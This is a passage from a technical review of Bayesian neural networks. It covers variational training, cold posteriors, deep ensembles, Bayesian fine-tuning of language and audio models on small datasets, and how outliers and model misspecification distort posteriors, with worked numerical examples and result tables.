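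A real network has too many directions to list, so training uses random draws of Gaussian noise. For each draw, the algorithm solves a least-squares problem to find the part that leaves the training losses unchanged, up to a linear approximation. It scales that part and the remainder separately, adds both to the mean weights, and takes a gradient step on the ELBO. Because the free directions change as the mean moves, the algorithm updates each draw from minibatch to minibatch and mixes in fresh noise. This takes several extra backward passes per update.

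The table compares VIKING with IVON, the mean-field method of Shen and colleagues. Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothing, SVHN has photographs of house numbers, and Imagenette has images from ten ImageNet classes. Lower log loss and calibration error are better.

| Dataset | Accuracy: VIKING | Accuracy: IVON | Log loss: VIKING | Log loss: IVON | Calibration error: VIKING | Calibration error: IVON |
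|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.1% | 98.9% | 0.055 | 0.043 | 0.096 | 0.077 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 90.0% | 89.7% | 0.332 | 0.335 | 0.075 | 0.073 |
| SVHN | 96.0% | 94.3% | 0.177 | 0.302 | 0.028 | 0.082 |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.7% | 83.5% | 0.407 | 0.817 | 0.041 | 0.086 |
| Imagenette | 88.7% | 87.6% | 0.403 | 0.656 | 0.077 | 0.069 |

VIKING was more accurate on all five datasets, but IVON had the lower expected calibration error (ECE) on three. Fadel and colleagues report an ECE of 0.247 for the MAP network on MNIST, but the network's accuracy of 98.6% and average confidence of 99.6% would limit it to 0.018 if bins were weighted by size. They must have calculated ECE differently, so the log loss is a safer guide. It clearly favours VIKING on the last three datasets.

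IVON may also have been at a disadvantage because the search for its best settings covered batch size, learning rate and training time, but not the initial curvature, to which it is sensitive. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was far below the 92.7% that Shen and colleagues reported for a network of similar size. The point estimate was also much weaker here, so the general training set-up accounts for some of the gap. An ensemble of five networks was more accurate than VIKING on CIFAR-10, at 91.9%, but its log loss was also higher, at 0.486.

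VIKING's objective also multiplies the KL term by a factor between $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-6}$. If the log-likelihood is a sum over the training set, as in the paper's formula, this is equivalent to counting every example at least 10,000 times. If the software averages the loss, the correct factor for 60,000 MNIST images would be about $1.7 \times 10^{-5}$, and some of these settings would not reduce the KL term below its correct weight. Under the formula as written, the factor heavily sharpens the posterior, so VIKING's good results are little evidence about the exact posterior.

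### Cold posteriors

Wenzel and colleagues tested whether the exact posterior would predict well if one could sample from it. They raised the posterior density to the power $1/T$, where $T$ is the temperature. A temperature of 1 gives the ordinary posterior, and a lower temperature gives a sharper, "cold" posterior. In Langevin sampling, this means multiplying the variance of the added noise by $T$.

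In the one-weight model, a temperature of 0.1 leaves the mean at 0.83 and reduces the variance from 1/6 to 1/60. A cold posterior increases the weight of both the data and the prior, so its peak stays at the MAP estimate, whereas a smaller KL term increases only the data's weight.

For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, the ordinary posterior (temperature 1) predicted worse than a single network trained with SGD. Temperatures below 0.1 improved both accuracy and log loss, and predictions at 0.0001 still beat the single network's. A text classifier for film reviews did best at temperatures between about 0.01 and 0.2. Wenzel and colleagues found that many earlier papers had reduced the temperature or the KL term, in one case through a programming mistake. They knew of no published Bayesian network that performed well at a temperature of 1.

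If the prior and likelihood were right, sharpening the posterior should make predictions worse on average. The finding suggests a fault in the sampling, the prior or the likelihood. Wenzel and colleagues checked their sampler on data simulated from the prior. It agreed with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, and both did best at a temperature of 1, which makes a general bias in the sampler less likely.

They suspected the prior, since networks drawn from it assigned nearly every image to the same few classes. A cold posterior reduces the influence of such networks by concentrating near weights that fit well. Izmailov and colleagues provide evidence against this explanation. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and found that performance changed little when they varied the width of the prior or replaced the Gaussian with a logistic distribution or a mixture of Gaussians. All these priors treat the weights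 as independent, so a prior chosen for the functions it produces might have made more difference.

Izmailov and colleagues instead call the effect "largely an artifact of data augmentation". Augmentation means training on randomly shifted or flipped copies of each image. The copies contain more information than one image but less than the same number of new images, which the usual likelihood does not account for. Without augmentation, they found little need for a temperature below 1, and the Bayesian networks beat both standard training and deep ensembles on ordinary test data. Image augmentation cannot explain the earlier result on film reviews, though. Izmailov and colleagues used the same text network and did not find that it needed a cold posterior, so that disagreement may have another cause.

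The likelihood may also overstate the noise in the labels. Suppose a dataset includes an image only if five people independently gave it the same label. If the network assigns that label probability $p$, the probability that all five choose it is $p^5$. The usual likelihood uses $p$, so it treats the label as less reliable than it is. Counting each example five times would correct this, but the same adjustment is harmful when many labels are wrong, because it also counts the errors five times.

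Coker and colleagues also suggest that, in mean-field networks, reducing the KL term may compensate for that term's tendency to hold wide networks near the prior. A cold variational network could therefore predict better because cooling corrects the approximation, even if the model itself has no fault. The explanations are compatible, and the evidence for augmentation is the most direct, but only for images.

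### Whether deep ensembles are Bayesian

As the temperature approaches zero, a cold posterior concentrates on MAP estimates, so averaging its samples becomes similar to averaging separately trained networks. Wilson and Izmailov regard deep ensembles as approximate Bayesian averaging because the posterior should put much of its probability near weights that fit well, and ensemble members have such weights.

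*Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang, 2025) argues that ensembles perform exact Bayesian averaging if the prior can depend on the data. The paper contrasts this with work by Wild and colleagues, who conclude that ensembles are not Bayesian unless the members train together with a term that rewards diversity. That conclusion assumes a prior chosen before training.

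This version of empirical Bayes uses the prior that makes the observed data most probable. If any prior is allowed, the best one puts all its probability on weight settings that maximise the likelihood. These settings all have the same likelihood, so the posterior equals the prior. An ensemble of five maximum-likelihood networks, each with probability 1/5, is one such posterior. The expected log-likelihood in the ELBO is then as high as possible, and the KL term is zero.

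The proof requires every member to reach the maximum likelihood exactly, but real training often stops earlier or includes a penalty. If two members had equal prior probability and one had a total log-likelihood 3 nats higher, its posterior probability would be about 20 times the other's, but an ensemble would weight them equally.

A bigger difficulty is that the result applies just as well to one network. A prior with all its probability on a single maximum-likelihood estimate also satisfies the conditions, so the theorem gives no reason to train five networks. In the one-weight model, the likelihood has only one maximum, at $w = 1$, and every member of a maximum-likelihood ensemble would end up there. The ensemble would then show no uncertainty about the slope after only two observations, and its predictive variance at $x^* = 10$ would be 1, compared with 17.7 under the original prior.

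Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues acknowledge that such priors may be too strong and that their theorem does not identify which one gives the best uncertainty estimates. They also cite Abe and colleagues, who found that a single larger network as accurate as an ensemble gave equally good uncertainty estimates. An ensemble's disagreement depends on how many different solutions fit the data and which of them training finds. A flexible network may fit forty examples in many ways, but the random starts and the optimiser determine how much the solutions it finds differ, and nobody chose either to represent what was plausible before seeing the data.

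## What weight uncertainty adds when training data are few

Averaging over weights should help most when few examples leave many weight settings plausible. In the one-weight model, the MAP and Bayesian predictions are Gaussians with the same mean. Their variances are 1 and $1+v$, where $v$ is the epistemic variance at the new input. If the prior and the noise model are right, averaging improves the expected log score by

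$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(v - \log(1+v)\right)$$

nats. At $x^* = 10$ the improvement is 6.9 nats with the original two observations, 0.03 with fifty observations at each input and 0.0004 with 500 at each. At $x^* = 1$ it is only 0.006 nats even with two observations, because the remaining doubt about the slope hardly affects the prediction there.

Averaging predictions over plausible weights matters most when data are few. The prior also has the most influence then, so a poor prior harms the predictions most.

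### Three sources of gain

When a Bayesian network beats a conventionally trained one on a small dataset, the gain can come from regularisation, averaging or pretraining.

MAP training gets the benefit of regularisation by the prior too, so a MAP network is the control for it.

One can measure the effect of averaging by comparing the averaged prediction with a single prediction from the mean weights of the same fitted posterior.

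Pretraining adds information from another, usually much larger, dataset. A Bayesian network can use this information by centring its prior on the pretrained weights, but point estimation can also start from those weights or use the same prior.

Variational training complicates the comparison because it adds noise to the weights while fitting them. If $L$ is the training loss and each weight has mean $m_i$ and a small standard deviation $s_i$, the expected loss is approximately

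$$L(m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i s_i^2\, \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial m_i^2}.$$

The second term penalises mean weights at which the loss has high curvature. This penalty also regularises the network, but it comes from the spread of the approximate posterior, and MAP training lacks it. The mean weights of a variational network can therefore predict better than a MAP estimate, even without averaging predictions over the posterior.

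### Digit classifiers trained on 500 to 5,000 images

Raina and Schmah (2025) provide the most direct test of small training sets in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*. They trained LeNet-5 on 500, 1,000 and 5,000 MNIST digits, both with Bayes by Backprop and conventionally. They checked whether each network's uncertainty distinguished digits from four other collections: clothing (FashionMNIST), characters from 50 alphabets (Omniglot), Japanese characters (KMNIST) and letters in various fonts (notMNIST).

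The score for the point estimate was softmax entropy, the entropy of its predicted class probabilities. The score for the Bayesian network was predictive entropy, the entropy of the class probabilities after averaging them over 500 draws of the weights. The last two columns show the mean AUROC over the four collections.

| Training images | Accuracy: point | Accuracy: Bayesian | FashionMNIST AUROC: point | FashionMNIST AUROC: Bayesian | Average AUROC: point | Average AUROC: Bayesian |
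|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 84.20% | 92.56% | 0.524 | 0.831 | 0.468 | 0.858 |
| 1,000 | 88.26% | 95.22% | 0.680 | 0.846 | 0.733 | 0.918 |
| 5,000 | 97.01% | 97.92% | 0.793 | 0.942 | 0.794 | 0.956 |

As expected, the Bayesian network's advantage in accuracy shrinks from 8.4 percentage points to 0.9 as the training set grows. Its advantage in detecting unfamiliar images also shrinks but is still large at 5,000 training images, when the two networks are almost equally accurate. Mutual information, the epistemic part of the entropy, did about as well as predictive entropy in most of the MNIST tests.

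Part of the gap at 500 images reflects a very poor baseline. On Omniglot, softmax entropy had an AUROC of 0.145, far below chance, so the point estimate was usually more confident about foreign characters than about digits. Reversing the entropy ranking would have given an AUROC of 0.855.

Whether the Bayesian network does better than the point estimate also depends on the score used. Raina and Schmah tried a nearest-neighbour score, which measures how far an image's logits (the outputs before conversion to probabilities) are from those of similar training images. With this score, the point estimate did better on Omniglot at every training size, with an AUROC of 0.991 against 0.883 at 500 images. It also did better on notMNIST, while the Bayesian network did better on the other two collections.

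They also designed a version of this score that accounts for the neighbours' classes. With 1,000 images, it raised the point estimate's average AUROC from 0.733 to 0.870, closing about three quarters of the gap to the Bayesian network's predictive entropy without using a distribution over weights. The ordinary network's logits evidently contained much of the information needed to recognise unfamiliar images. The new score also improved the Bayesian network's result, to 0.938.

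### Whether the baseline was fair

The comparison gives the Bayesian network several advantages. Raina and Schmah tuned its prior, a mixture of Gaussians with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.5, and multiplied the KL term by 0.1. They saved its parameters whenever accuracy on held-out images improved. They describe the conventional network's training as approximate maximum likelihood and mention no penalty on its weights. A MAP network with the same prior and stopping rule would have been a better control.

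Averaging is unlikely to explain most of the difference in accuracy. In the CIFAR-10 experiment by Shen and colleagues, averaging predictions over 64 draws of the weights made IVON only 0.2 points more accurate than using its mean weights. Regularisation seems the more likely cause of an 8-point gain, but only testing the Bayesian network with its mean weights could confirm this.

The training settings also cast doubt on how much the fitted uncertainty reflects the data. Raina and Schmah held back a fifth of each training set, so a set of 500 images left 400 for training. These filled two minibatches of up to 256, so 200 epochs gave 400 updates. Each Adam update usually moves a parameter by no more than about the learning rate, here 0.001, so the spread parameter $\rho$ could rise from its starting value of −5 to about −4.6. The standard deviation of a typical weight would then stay between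 0.007 and 0.010 whatever the images contained. With 5,000 images there were 3,200 updates, enough for the spread to change much more.

The CIFAR-10 experiment has a stronger baseline. Both networks were ResNet-18 classifiers pretrained on ImageNet, and both had 5,000 CIFAR-10 images for training and validation. The Bayesian network used the pretrained weights to set its prior. It was 87.95% accurate, compared with 86.13% for conventional fine-tuning. Its predictive entropy had an average AUROC of 0.912, compared with 0.905 for softmax entropy. Mutual information did much worse, with an average of 0.687 and 0.564 on pictures of textures.

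Raina and Schmah attribute this failure to the simple Gaussian prior, since mutual information worked well with the mixture prior on MNIST. They may be right, but the two experiments also differ in architecture, images and pretraining. Even the small gain from predictive entropy could have come from the learning rate, which was five times higher for the conventional network. The Bayesian advantage was much smaller when both networks had the same pretrained starting point, but that comparison also used a different dataset.

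### What pretraining contributes

Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2022), in *Pre-Train Your Loss*, compared five combinations that help to separate the sources of gain. From best to worst, they ranked:

1. Bayesian inference with a prior learned from pretraining
2. A point estimate with the same learned prior
3. A point estimate that only started from pretrained weights
4. Bayesian inference with a zero-centred prior and no pretraining
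5. A point estimate with a zero-centred prior and no pretraining

An ordinary pretrained network outperformed a Bayesian network without pretraining, so pretraining mattered more than Bayesian inference. Bayesian inference still improved on the point estimate when both had the same prior.

The advantage of the learned prior depended heavily on tuning. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 training images, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues reported an error of 27% for a MAP estimate with a learned prior and 36% for standard pretraining. Harvey, Petrov and Hughes (2024), in *Transfer Learning with Informative Priors*, repeated the comparison and tuned every method separately at each training size. With this tuning, standard pretraining had an error of 19%, and the gap between the two methods fell from 9 points to less than 3.

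Harvey and colleagues compared three priors, using MAP training from the same pretrained weights $\mu$ each time. The standard prior is centred on zero and penalises $\lVert w \rVert^2$. The second is centred on $\mu$ and penalises $\lVert w - \mu \rVert^2$, which keeps the weights close to their pretrained values. The third is also centred on $\mu$ but uses a covariance from SWAG, which lets the weights change more in some directions than in others. The table gives some of their test accuracies.

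| Task and images per class | Centred on zero | Centred on $\mu$ | Centred on $\mu$, SWAG covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1 | 22.0% | 20.7% | 15.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 100 | 80.9% | 81.9% | 83.5% |
| Pet breeds, 1 | 17.3% | 7.0% | 6.6% |
| Pet breeds, 10 | 54.8% | 55.5% | 57.4% |
| Aircraft models, 10 | 40.6% | 51.3% | 50.9% |
| Aircraft models, 50 | 85.7% | 85.9% | 84.2% |

The informative priors improved accuracy by more than 10 points on aircraft with ten images per class, but the benefit almost disappeared at fifty. They made little or no difference on flowers and skin lesions. With one image per class, they did worse on CIFAR-10 and pets, although a naive reading of Bayes' rule suggests that priors should help most when data are scarcest.

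One likely reason is that the strength of a prior needs tuning, and a tiny dataset has few examples to tune it on. Harvey and colleagues set aside a fifth of the images for tuning. With one image for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, they had two images for choosing the prior's strength and the learning rate.

These experiments use only MAP estimates, so they measure the effects of pretraining and regularisation, not of averaging over weights. However, Harvey and colleagues point out that their standard pretrained network did at least as well on CIFAR-10 as the full Bayesian results in the earlier paper. They expect deep ensembles to improve on that network but did not test them.

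### Fine-tuning language models with Bayesian-LoRA

Fine-tuning a large language model on a few thousand questions also involves fitting many weights to few examples. Low-rank adapters (LoRA) keep the pretrained weight matrices fixed and add the product $BA$ of two much smaller trainable matrices to each chosen one. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 9, LoRA trains 73,728 numbers, while full fine-tuning would train 16.8 million.

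*Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed values in the LoRA factors $A$ and $B$ with a distribution. Each factor has its own random 9 × 9 matrix, which learned projections expand to the size of the factor, and the method adds a little noise. The entries of the small matrix start as independent Gaussians, and a normalising flow (a learned invertible function) transforms them so that they can depend on one another. Training maximises an evidence lower bound (ELBO). The method has 4.9 million trainable parameters, compared with 4.48 million for ordinary LoRA, and takes about 1.2 times as long to train.

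Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a model with seven billion weights, on six question-answering tasks. Two are versions of WinoGrande, in which the model chooses which of two options fills a blank. ARC-Challenge, ARC-Easy and OpenBookQA contain science questions, and BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions about a passage. The baselines include a checkpoint ensemble, which averages networks saved during one training run, and BLoB, a variational method that treats the adapter weights as independent. The results in the table are averages over the six tasks.

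| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP | 75.9% | 0.180 | 1.42 |
| Checkpoint ensemble | 75.7% | 0.152 | 1.06 |
| Temperature scaling | 75.7% | 0.064 | 0.60 |
| Laplace approximation | 76.1% | 0.048 | 0.57 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 72.6% | 0.152 | 1.06 |
| BLoB, 10 draws | 77.6% | 0.051 | 0.53 |
| Bayesian-LoRA, 4 draws | 78.0% | 0.050 | 0.56 |

Bayesian-LoRA is much better calibrated than MAP and about two percentage points more accurate. Temperature scaling achieves about 90% of Bayesian-LoRA's reduction in ECE and 95% of its reduction in log loss, but it cannot improve accuracy. The accuracy gain is therefore stronger evidence for the Bayesian method than the calibration gain.

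The largest improvement in calibration was on the smaller WinoGrande dataset, where the ECE fell from 0.308 with MAP to 0.049 with Bayesian-LoRA. But Bayesian-LoRA's log loss there was 0.79, worse than the 0.69 from giving each of the two options a probability of one half, so the network must have given some wrong answers very high probabilities. The Laplace approximation scored 0.66. MAP scored 2.75, which indicates severe overfitting even though Lin and colleagues stopped training early based on validation loss.

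Lin and colleagues also tested on OpenBookQA whether the distribution over weights caused the improvement. When they forced its variance close to zero and removed the flow, accuracy was 77.8% and ECE was 0.098, almost the same as with ordinary LoRA. The full method had an accuracy of 81.6% and an ECE of 0.057. The improvement therefore depends on the distribution, but the experiment changed both training and prediction, so it does not separate the effect of noisy training from that of averaging. The flow added 2.6 percentage points to accuracy and hardly affected ECE.

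Lin and colleagues also tested their OpenBookQA-trained models on other subjects without further training. The ARC questions are similar to the training questions, while the university and professional subjects differ more. The table gives the ECE.

| Test subject | MAP | Temperature scaling | Laplace | BLoB | Bayesian-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.222 | 0.094 | 0.055 | 0.096 | 0.081 |
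| ARC-Easy | 0.158 | 0.063 | 0.031 | 0.055 | 0.052 |
| Computer science | 0.342 | 0.164 | 0.145 | 0.126 | 0.111 |
| Engineering | 0.384 | 0.161 | 0.128 | 0.223 | 0.204 |
| Law | 0.352 | 0.227 | 0.239 | 0.253 | 0.165 |
| Health | 0.342 | 0.174 | 0.176 | 0.164 | 0.129 |

The Laplace approximation was better calibrated than Bayesian-LoRA on both ARC tests and on engineering. Lin and colleagues argue that corrections fitted after training work well on questions similar to the training data but become outdated when the questions differ more. The results on computer science, law and health fit that explanation, but the engineering result does not. Bayesian-LoRA was also less accurate than MAP on engineering, at 37.5% compared with 41.2%.

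On law questions, Bayesian-LoRA had the lowest log loss of any method, 1.42, but assigning equal probability to each of the four options would score slightly better, at 1.39. Bayesian-LoRA is better calibrated on these questions than the other methods, but still too confident for its probabilities to be of much use.

Some of the differences between methods are no larger than the effect of tuning. When Lin and colleagues searched for better learning rates and weight decay on the larger WinoGrande dataset, the accuracy of Bayesian-LoRA rose from 74.3% to 76.3%, but its ECE also rose, from 0.030 to 0.079. They note that a deep ensemble of three networks needs about three times the training time and memory. Of the two kinds of ensemble, they report accuracy and calibration only for the less demanding checkpoint ensemble.

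### Audio questions and the effect of noisy training

*Improving Audio Question Answering with Variational Inference* (Chen, 2026) reports results for the mean weights separately, so readers can distinguish the effects of averaging from those of training. Chen fine-tuned low-rank adapters in Qwen2.5-Omni, a model with three billion weights that accepts sound as well as text. The training data were about 700 questions on marine mammal calls, 1,000 on the order and timing of sounds, and 6,400 on more complex recordings. The only baseline was AdamW. The results below are averages over the three types of question and ten training runs. The last column gives the share of questions that a model can answer with an error rate of at most 5%.

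| Training and prediction | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss | Answerable at 5% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 80.1% | 0.162 | 0.88 | 46.8% |
| IVON, means only | 80.4% | 0.117 | 0.68 | 57.0% |
| IVON, average of 8 draws | 80.4% | 0.100 | 0.62 | 59.0% |

Using the mean weights alone gives about three quarters of the improvement in calibration. The prior cannot explain this gain, because Chen set the L2 penalty to zero for both optimisers, which corresponds to an infinitely wide prior in IVON. Noise in the weights during training is a plausible cause, although the two optimisers also take different steps.

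Averaging added less in Chen's audio experiment than in Shen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, where it produced most of the gain in calibration. To keep training stable, Chen set IVON's effective number of examples to 10 million, about 1,200 times the number of training questions, which made the posterior extremely narrow. Draws from it differed little, so averaging them had less effect. Chen found that widening the distribution slightly at prediction time improved calibration further but slightly reduced accuracy. With four draws or fewer, averaging could be less accurate than using the mean weights.

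On the hardest questions, those about order and timing, IVON with eight draws reduced the ECE from 0.262 to 0.156, while accuracy stayed at about 67%. The share of questions answerable at a 5% error rate rose from 6.3% to 24.6%, so IVON's confidence also distinguished correct answers from wrong ones better. Temperature scaling would have been a useful second baseline, since it did well in the Bayesian-LoRA experiments. Chen did not test shifted tasks.

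### Comparisons with ensembles on small datasets

A deep ensemble is a harder baseline than a single network because, like a Bayesian neural network, it averages different predictions. *Bayesian Neural Networks versus deep ensembles for uncertainty quantification* (Farris, Artrith and colleagues, 2025) compares five-network ensembles with two variational methods. One is mean-field. The other, called radial, multiplies all the weight noise in a draw by a shared random factor, so the weights are not independent. The networks predicted the energy of titanium dioxide structures and the forces on their atoms. Each network had 2,642 weights, and the smaller training set contained 1,265 structures.

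| Method | Energy: mean absolute error (meV/atom) | Energy: RMSE (meV/atom) | Force: RMSE (eV/Å) | Energy: log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five | 35 | 291 | 2.64 | −3.3 |
| Mean-field | 54 | 259 | 1.65 | −0.5 |
| Radial | 77 | 466 | 1.43 | 58 |

The ensemble had the smallest typical energy error and by far the best log loss. Its uncertainty had a rank correlation of 0.45 with its errors, compared with 0.28 for mean-field and 0.19 for radial. The mean-field network had a lower root mean squared error than the ensemble for energy, and both variational methods had a lower one for forces, which means they made fewer very large errors. With 6,330 training structures, the ensemble had the lowest error on forces as well.

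Farris and colleagues suggest that the prior's regularisation explains the Bayesian networks' advantage on forces when data are few. Averaging predictions cannot explain it, because forces from individual draws varied too much and they used the mean weights alone instead. But the training losses also differed. The ensemble gave forces a fixed weight of 10%, whereas the Bayesian networks had separate noise levels for energy and force, tuned on validation data. The comparison lacks a single MAP network with the same tuned noise levels, which would show whether the prior was responsible.

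In *Bayesian Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA model* (2025), a tuned ensemble also did about as well as a Bayesian network on three small tabular datasets. The Bayesian network's prediction is a sum of simpler functions of the inputs. The ensemble's tuning covered the number of networks, their architecture, the learning rate, the training time and the L2 penalty. On Boston house prices, the Bayesian network had a root mean squared error of 3.65 and the ensemble 3.92, but results varied by about 0.5 between trials. On car fuel consumption, the ensemble was slightly better, at 2.26 against 2.39. The Bayesian network had the better log loss on these two datasets, and the ensemble had the better log loss on the third, which concerns the age of abalone.

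*On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2026) gives clearer evidence that Bayesian networks can outperform ensembles, using samples from the posterior instead of a variational approximation. On the airfoil dataset, which has 1,503 measurements of wing noise, ten sampled members had a root mean squared error of 0.14, while an ensemble of 125 ordinary networks requiring similar computation had 0.29. Their log predictive densities were 0.77 and 0.03, respectively. On the ionosphere dataset, which has 351 radar signals in two classes, a single sampled member was 94.4% accurate and an ensemble of 8,000 networks was 91.5% accurate.

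These ensembles are large enough that a shortage of members cannot explain the result. However, averaging cannot remove an error that all the members share, so the result could also reflect how the individual networks were regularised. It does show that the weaker results of variational networks should not be attributed to Bayesian inference in general.

A Gaussian process would be another strong baseline for small regression problems. Exact inference on the 200 days of river data requires little more than factorising a 200-by-200 matrix, which takes a fraction of a second. In the ship-engine experiment by Foong and colleagues, the Gaussian process had a lower test error than the mean-field network even when both were trained on randomly chosen examples.

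## How outliers in the training data affect a Bayesian network

In the one-weight model, a single bad reading can shift the estimated slope substantially while reducing its posterior variance. The model had two observations, $y = 1.2$ at $x = 1$ and $y = 1.9$ at $x = 2$, with noise and prior variances of 1. Suppose a sensor fault adds a third observation, $y = 20$ at $x = 1$. The maximum-likelihood slope rises from 1.0 to $25/6 \approx 4.17$, and the posterior mean rises from 0.83 to $25/7 \approx 3.57$. The posterior variance falls from 1/6 to 1/7.

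The variance still depends only on the inputs, not the targets, because the model is linear and its Gaussian noise has a known variance. A reading of 20 therefore reduces the uncertainty exactly as much as a reading of 1 would, even though it makes the predictions less accurate. At $x^* = 10$, the 95% interval ran from 0.1 to 16.6 before the fault and runs from 28.1 to 43.4 after it.

The prior reduces the error but does not limit how large it can get. Each unit added to the bad target raises the posterior mean of the slope by 1/7, so a reading of 200 would give a slope of 29.3. Gagnon (2025), in *Simple proof of robustness for Bayesian heavy-tailed linear regression models*, calls a method non-robust if a single observation can have an arbitrarily large effect, and gives linear regression with normal errors as the standard example. Gagnon simulated 20 points around a line with a slope of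 1, then raised the last target in steps, and the posterior mean of the slope rose with it. In a least-squares fit to the same inputs, adding 100 to the last target raises the slope by 1.43.

### Learning the noise variance

The noise variance of 1 was an assumption, and a model that estimates the variance from the data behaves differently. When the variance is the same at every input, *Variational Variance* (2020) obtains the maximum-likelihood solution by minimising the squared error and then setting the variance to the mean squared residual. The two good readings alone give a variance of 0.025. Adding the bad reading makes the residuals −2.97, −6.43 and 15.83 and raises the variance to about 100.

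The table shows the effect on the Bayesian predictions at $x = 1$ with the original prior. The last column is the log loss for a new, correct reading of 1.

| Data and noise variance | Posterior mean of slope | Standard deviation of slope | 95% interval at $x = 1$ | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two good readings, 1 | 0.83 | 0.41 | −1.3 to 3.0 | 1.01 |
| With the outlier, 1 | 3.57 | 0.38 | 1.5 to 5.7 | 3.88 |
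| With the outlier, 100 | 0.24 | 0.97 | −19.5 to 19.9 | 3.23 |

With a variance of 100, each observation has a hundredth of its previous weight, so the posterior is almost the same as the prior. This removes the false confidence from the forecast but makes it nearly useless, and the forecast is just as wide at $x = 2$, where no sensor failed.

The posterior returns to the prior only if the prior's width stays fixed. Bayesian linear regression often makes the prior variance of the slope proportional to the noise variance, as Gagnon does. If the two variances are equal, the posterior mean stays at 3.57 whatever the noise variance, and the standard deviation of the slope grows to 3.8.

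A single outlier can inflate the variance even in a larger dataset. *Gradient conjugate priors and multi-layer neural networks* (2018) gives the example of 500 draws from a standard Gaussian plus one reading of 100. The maximum-likelihood mean is only 0.2, but the standard deviation is about 4.6. The gradient for the mean grows in proportion to the residual, while the gradient for the precision contains the squared residual.

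A network that outputs a separate variance for each input can limit how far an outlier's effect spreads. In the three-point example, this network can pass through the reading at $x = 2$ with a slope of 0.95 and give $x = 1$ a standard deviation of 13.5, wide enough to cover both readings there, 1.2 and 20. This works because the loss gradient for the predicted mean is proportional to $(\mu(x) - y)/\sigma^2(x)$, so readings have less influence where the predicted variance is large. *It Is Likely That Your Loss Should be a Likelihood* (2020) attributes the sensitivity of squared error to its fixed variance and reports that predicting the variance often improves accuracy and log-likelihood on unseen data.

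In the same fit, the line passes exactly through the only reading at $x = 2$, so the likelihood grows without limit as the variance there approaches zero. This is variance overfitting, which *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (2026) lists among the three main problems of these networks. An outlier with no close neighbours can cause the same problem in a flexible network, because the mean can bend to pass through it and the predicted variance there can then shrink.

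Dividing by the variance also weakens the influence of correct readings that the network has not yet learned to fit. In *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022) attribute training problems to the log-likelihood loss. They multiply each example's loss by its predicted variance raised to a power $\beta$. With $\beta = 1$, the multiplication cancels the division, so the mean trains as it would under squared error and is again fully sensitive to outliers. *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* generally did not encounter these optimisation problems in its experiments.

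### Wrong labels and extreme inputs

A mislabelled example usually does less damage than a corrupted measurement, because a measurement can be wrong by any amount. If one of 20 nearly identical images of a six is labelled "zero", the maximum-likelihood probability of a six is 0.95, which still favours the right answer. If a regression dataset contains 19 readings of 1 and one corrupted reading of 20 at the same input, the least-squares prediction is 1.95, nearly double the correct value.

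The cross-entropy loss has no upper limit, but its gradient with respect to each of the network's logits cannot exceed 1 in size. That gradient is the predicted probability of the logit's class, minus 1 if that class is the label. The gradient of squared error, in contrast, grows with the residual. To get the gradient for a weight, backpropagation multiplies the logit's gradient by the input to that weight, so a wrong label on an example with extreme inputs can still do a lot of harm.

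Extreme inputs are dangerous in regression too, and harder to notice. Suppose a gauge records an input of 1 as 10, so that the third observation in the one-weight model is $y = 1.2$ at $x = 10$. The posterior precision rises from 6 to 106, and the posterior mean falls from 0.83 to 0.16, with a standard deviation of 0.10. A slope of 1 is now more than eight standard deviations from the mean. Learning the noise variance would not expose the error, because the line passes close to the bad point and the mean squared residual is only 1.25.

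Gurevich and Stuke (2019), in *Robustness Against Outliers For Deep Neural Networks By Gradient Conjugate Priors*, write that Bayesian networks can detect outlying inputs at prediction time by assigning them high uncertainty, whereas outlying targets are visible only during training and distort the fit. However, an outlying input in the training data can prevent the network from detecting similar inputs later. In the example, training on the outlier lowers the predictive variance at $x^* = 10$ from 17.7 to 1.9, so if the gauge repeats the error, the network will no longer assign that input high uncertainty.

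### What the posterior converges to

All these failures are cases of misspecification, since no slope makes a Gaussian with a variance of 1 produce the occasional reading of 20. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, reviews what Bayesian inference learns in this situation. Under regularity conditions, the posterior concentrates on

$$\theta_{\text{KL}} = \arg\min_\theta \text{KL}\left(g \,\|\, p(\cdot\,;\theta)\right),$$

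where $g$ is the distribution that produced the data and $p(\cdot\,;\theta)$ is the model with parameters $\theta$. Minimising this divergence is the same as minimising the expected log loss. Log loss goes to infinity as the probability of an observation goes to zero, so a few observations that the model considers nearly impossible can determine the answer.

Suppose every reading is at $x = 1$, with 95% of readings centred on 1 and the other 5%, from a faulty sensor, centred on 20. With a slope of 1, a reading of 20 has a log loss of 181, compared with an average of 1.4 for a good reading. The slope that brings the model closest to the data distribution in KL divergence is $0.95 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 20 = 1.95$. With 100 readings, five of them faulty, the 95% posterior interval for the slope runs from 1.74 to 2.13. With 10,000 readings in the same proportion, it runs from 1.93 to 1.97, so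 more data narrow the interval around the wrong value. Jewson contrasts this with a poor prior, whose influence fades as data accumulate.

The interval is also too narrow as an interval for 1.95. The faulty readings give the targets a standard deviation of 4.3, so the estimate would vary by about $4.3/\sqrt{n}$ across repeated samples of $n$ readings, while the posterior standard deviation is about $1/\sqrt{n}$. More generally, as Jewson describes, a 95% posterior interval under misspecification need not contain even the KL-closest value 95% of the time.

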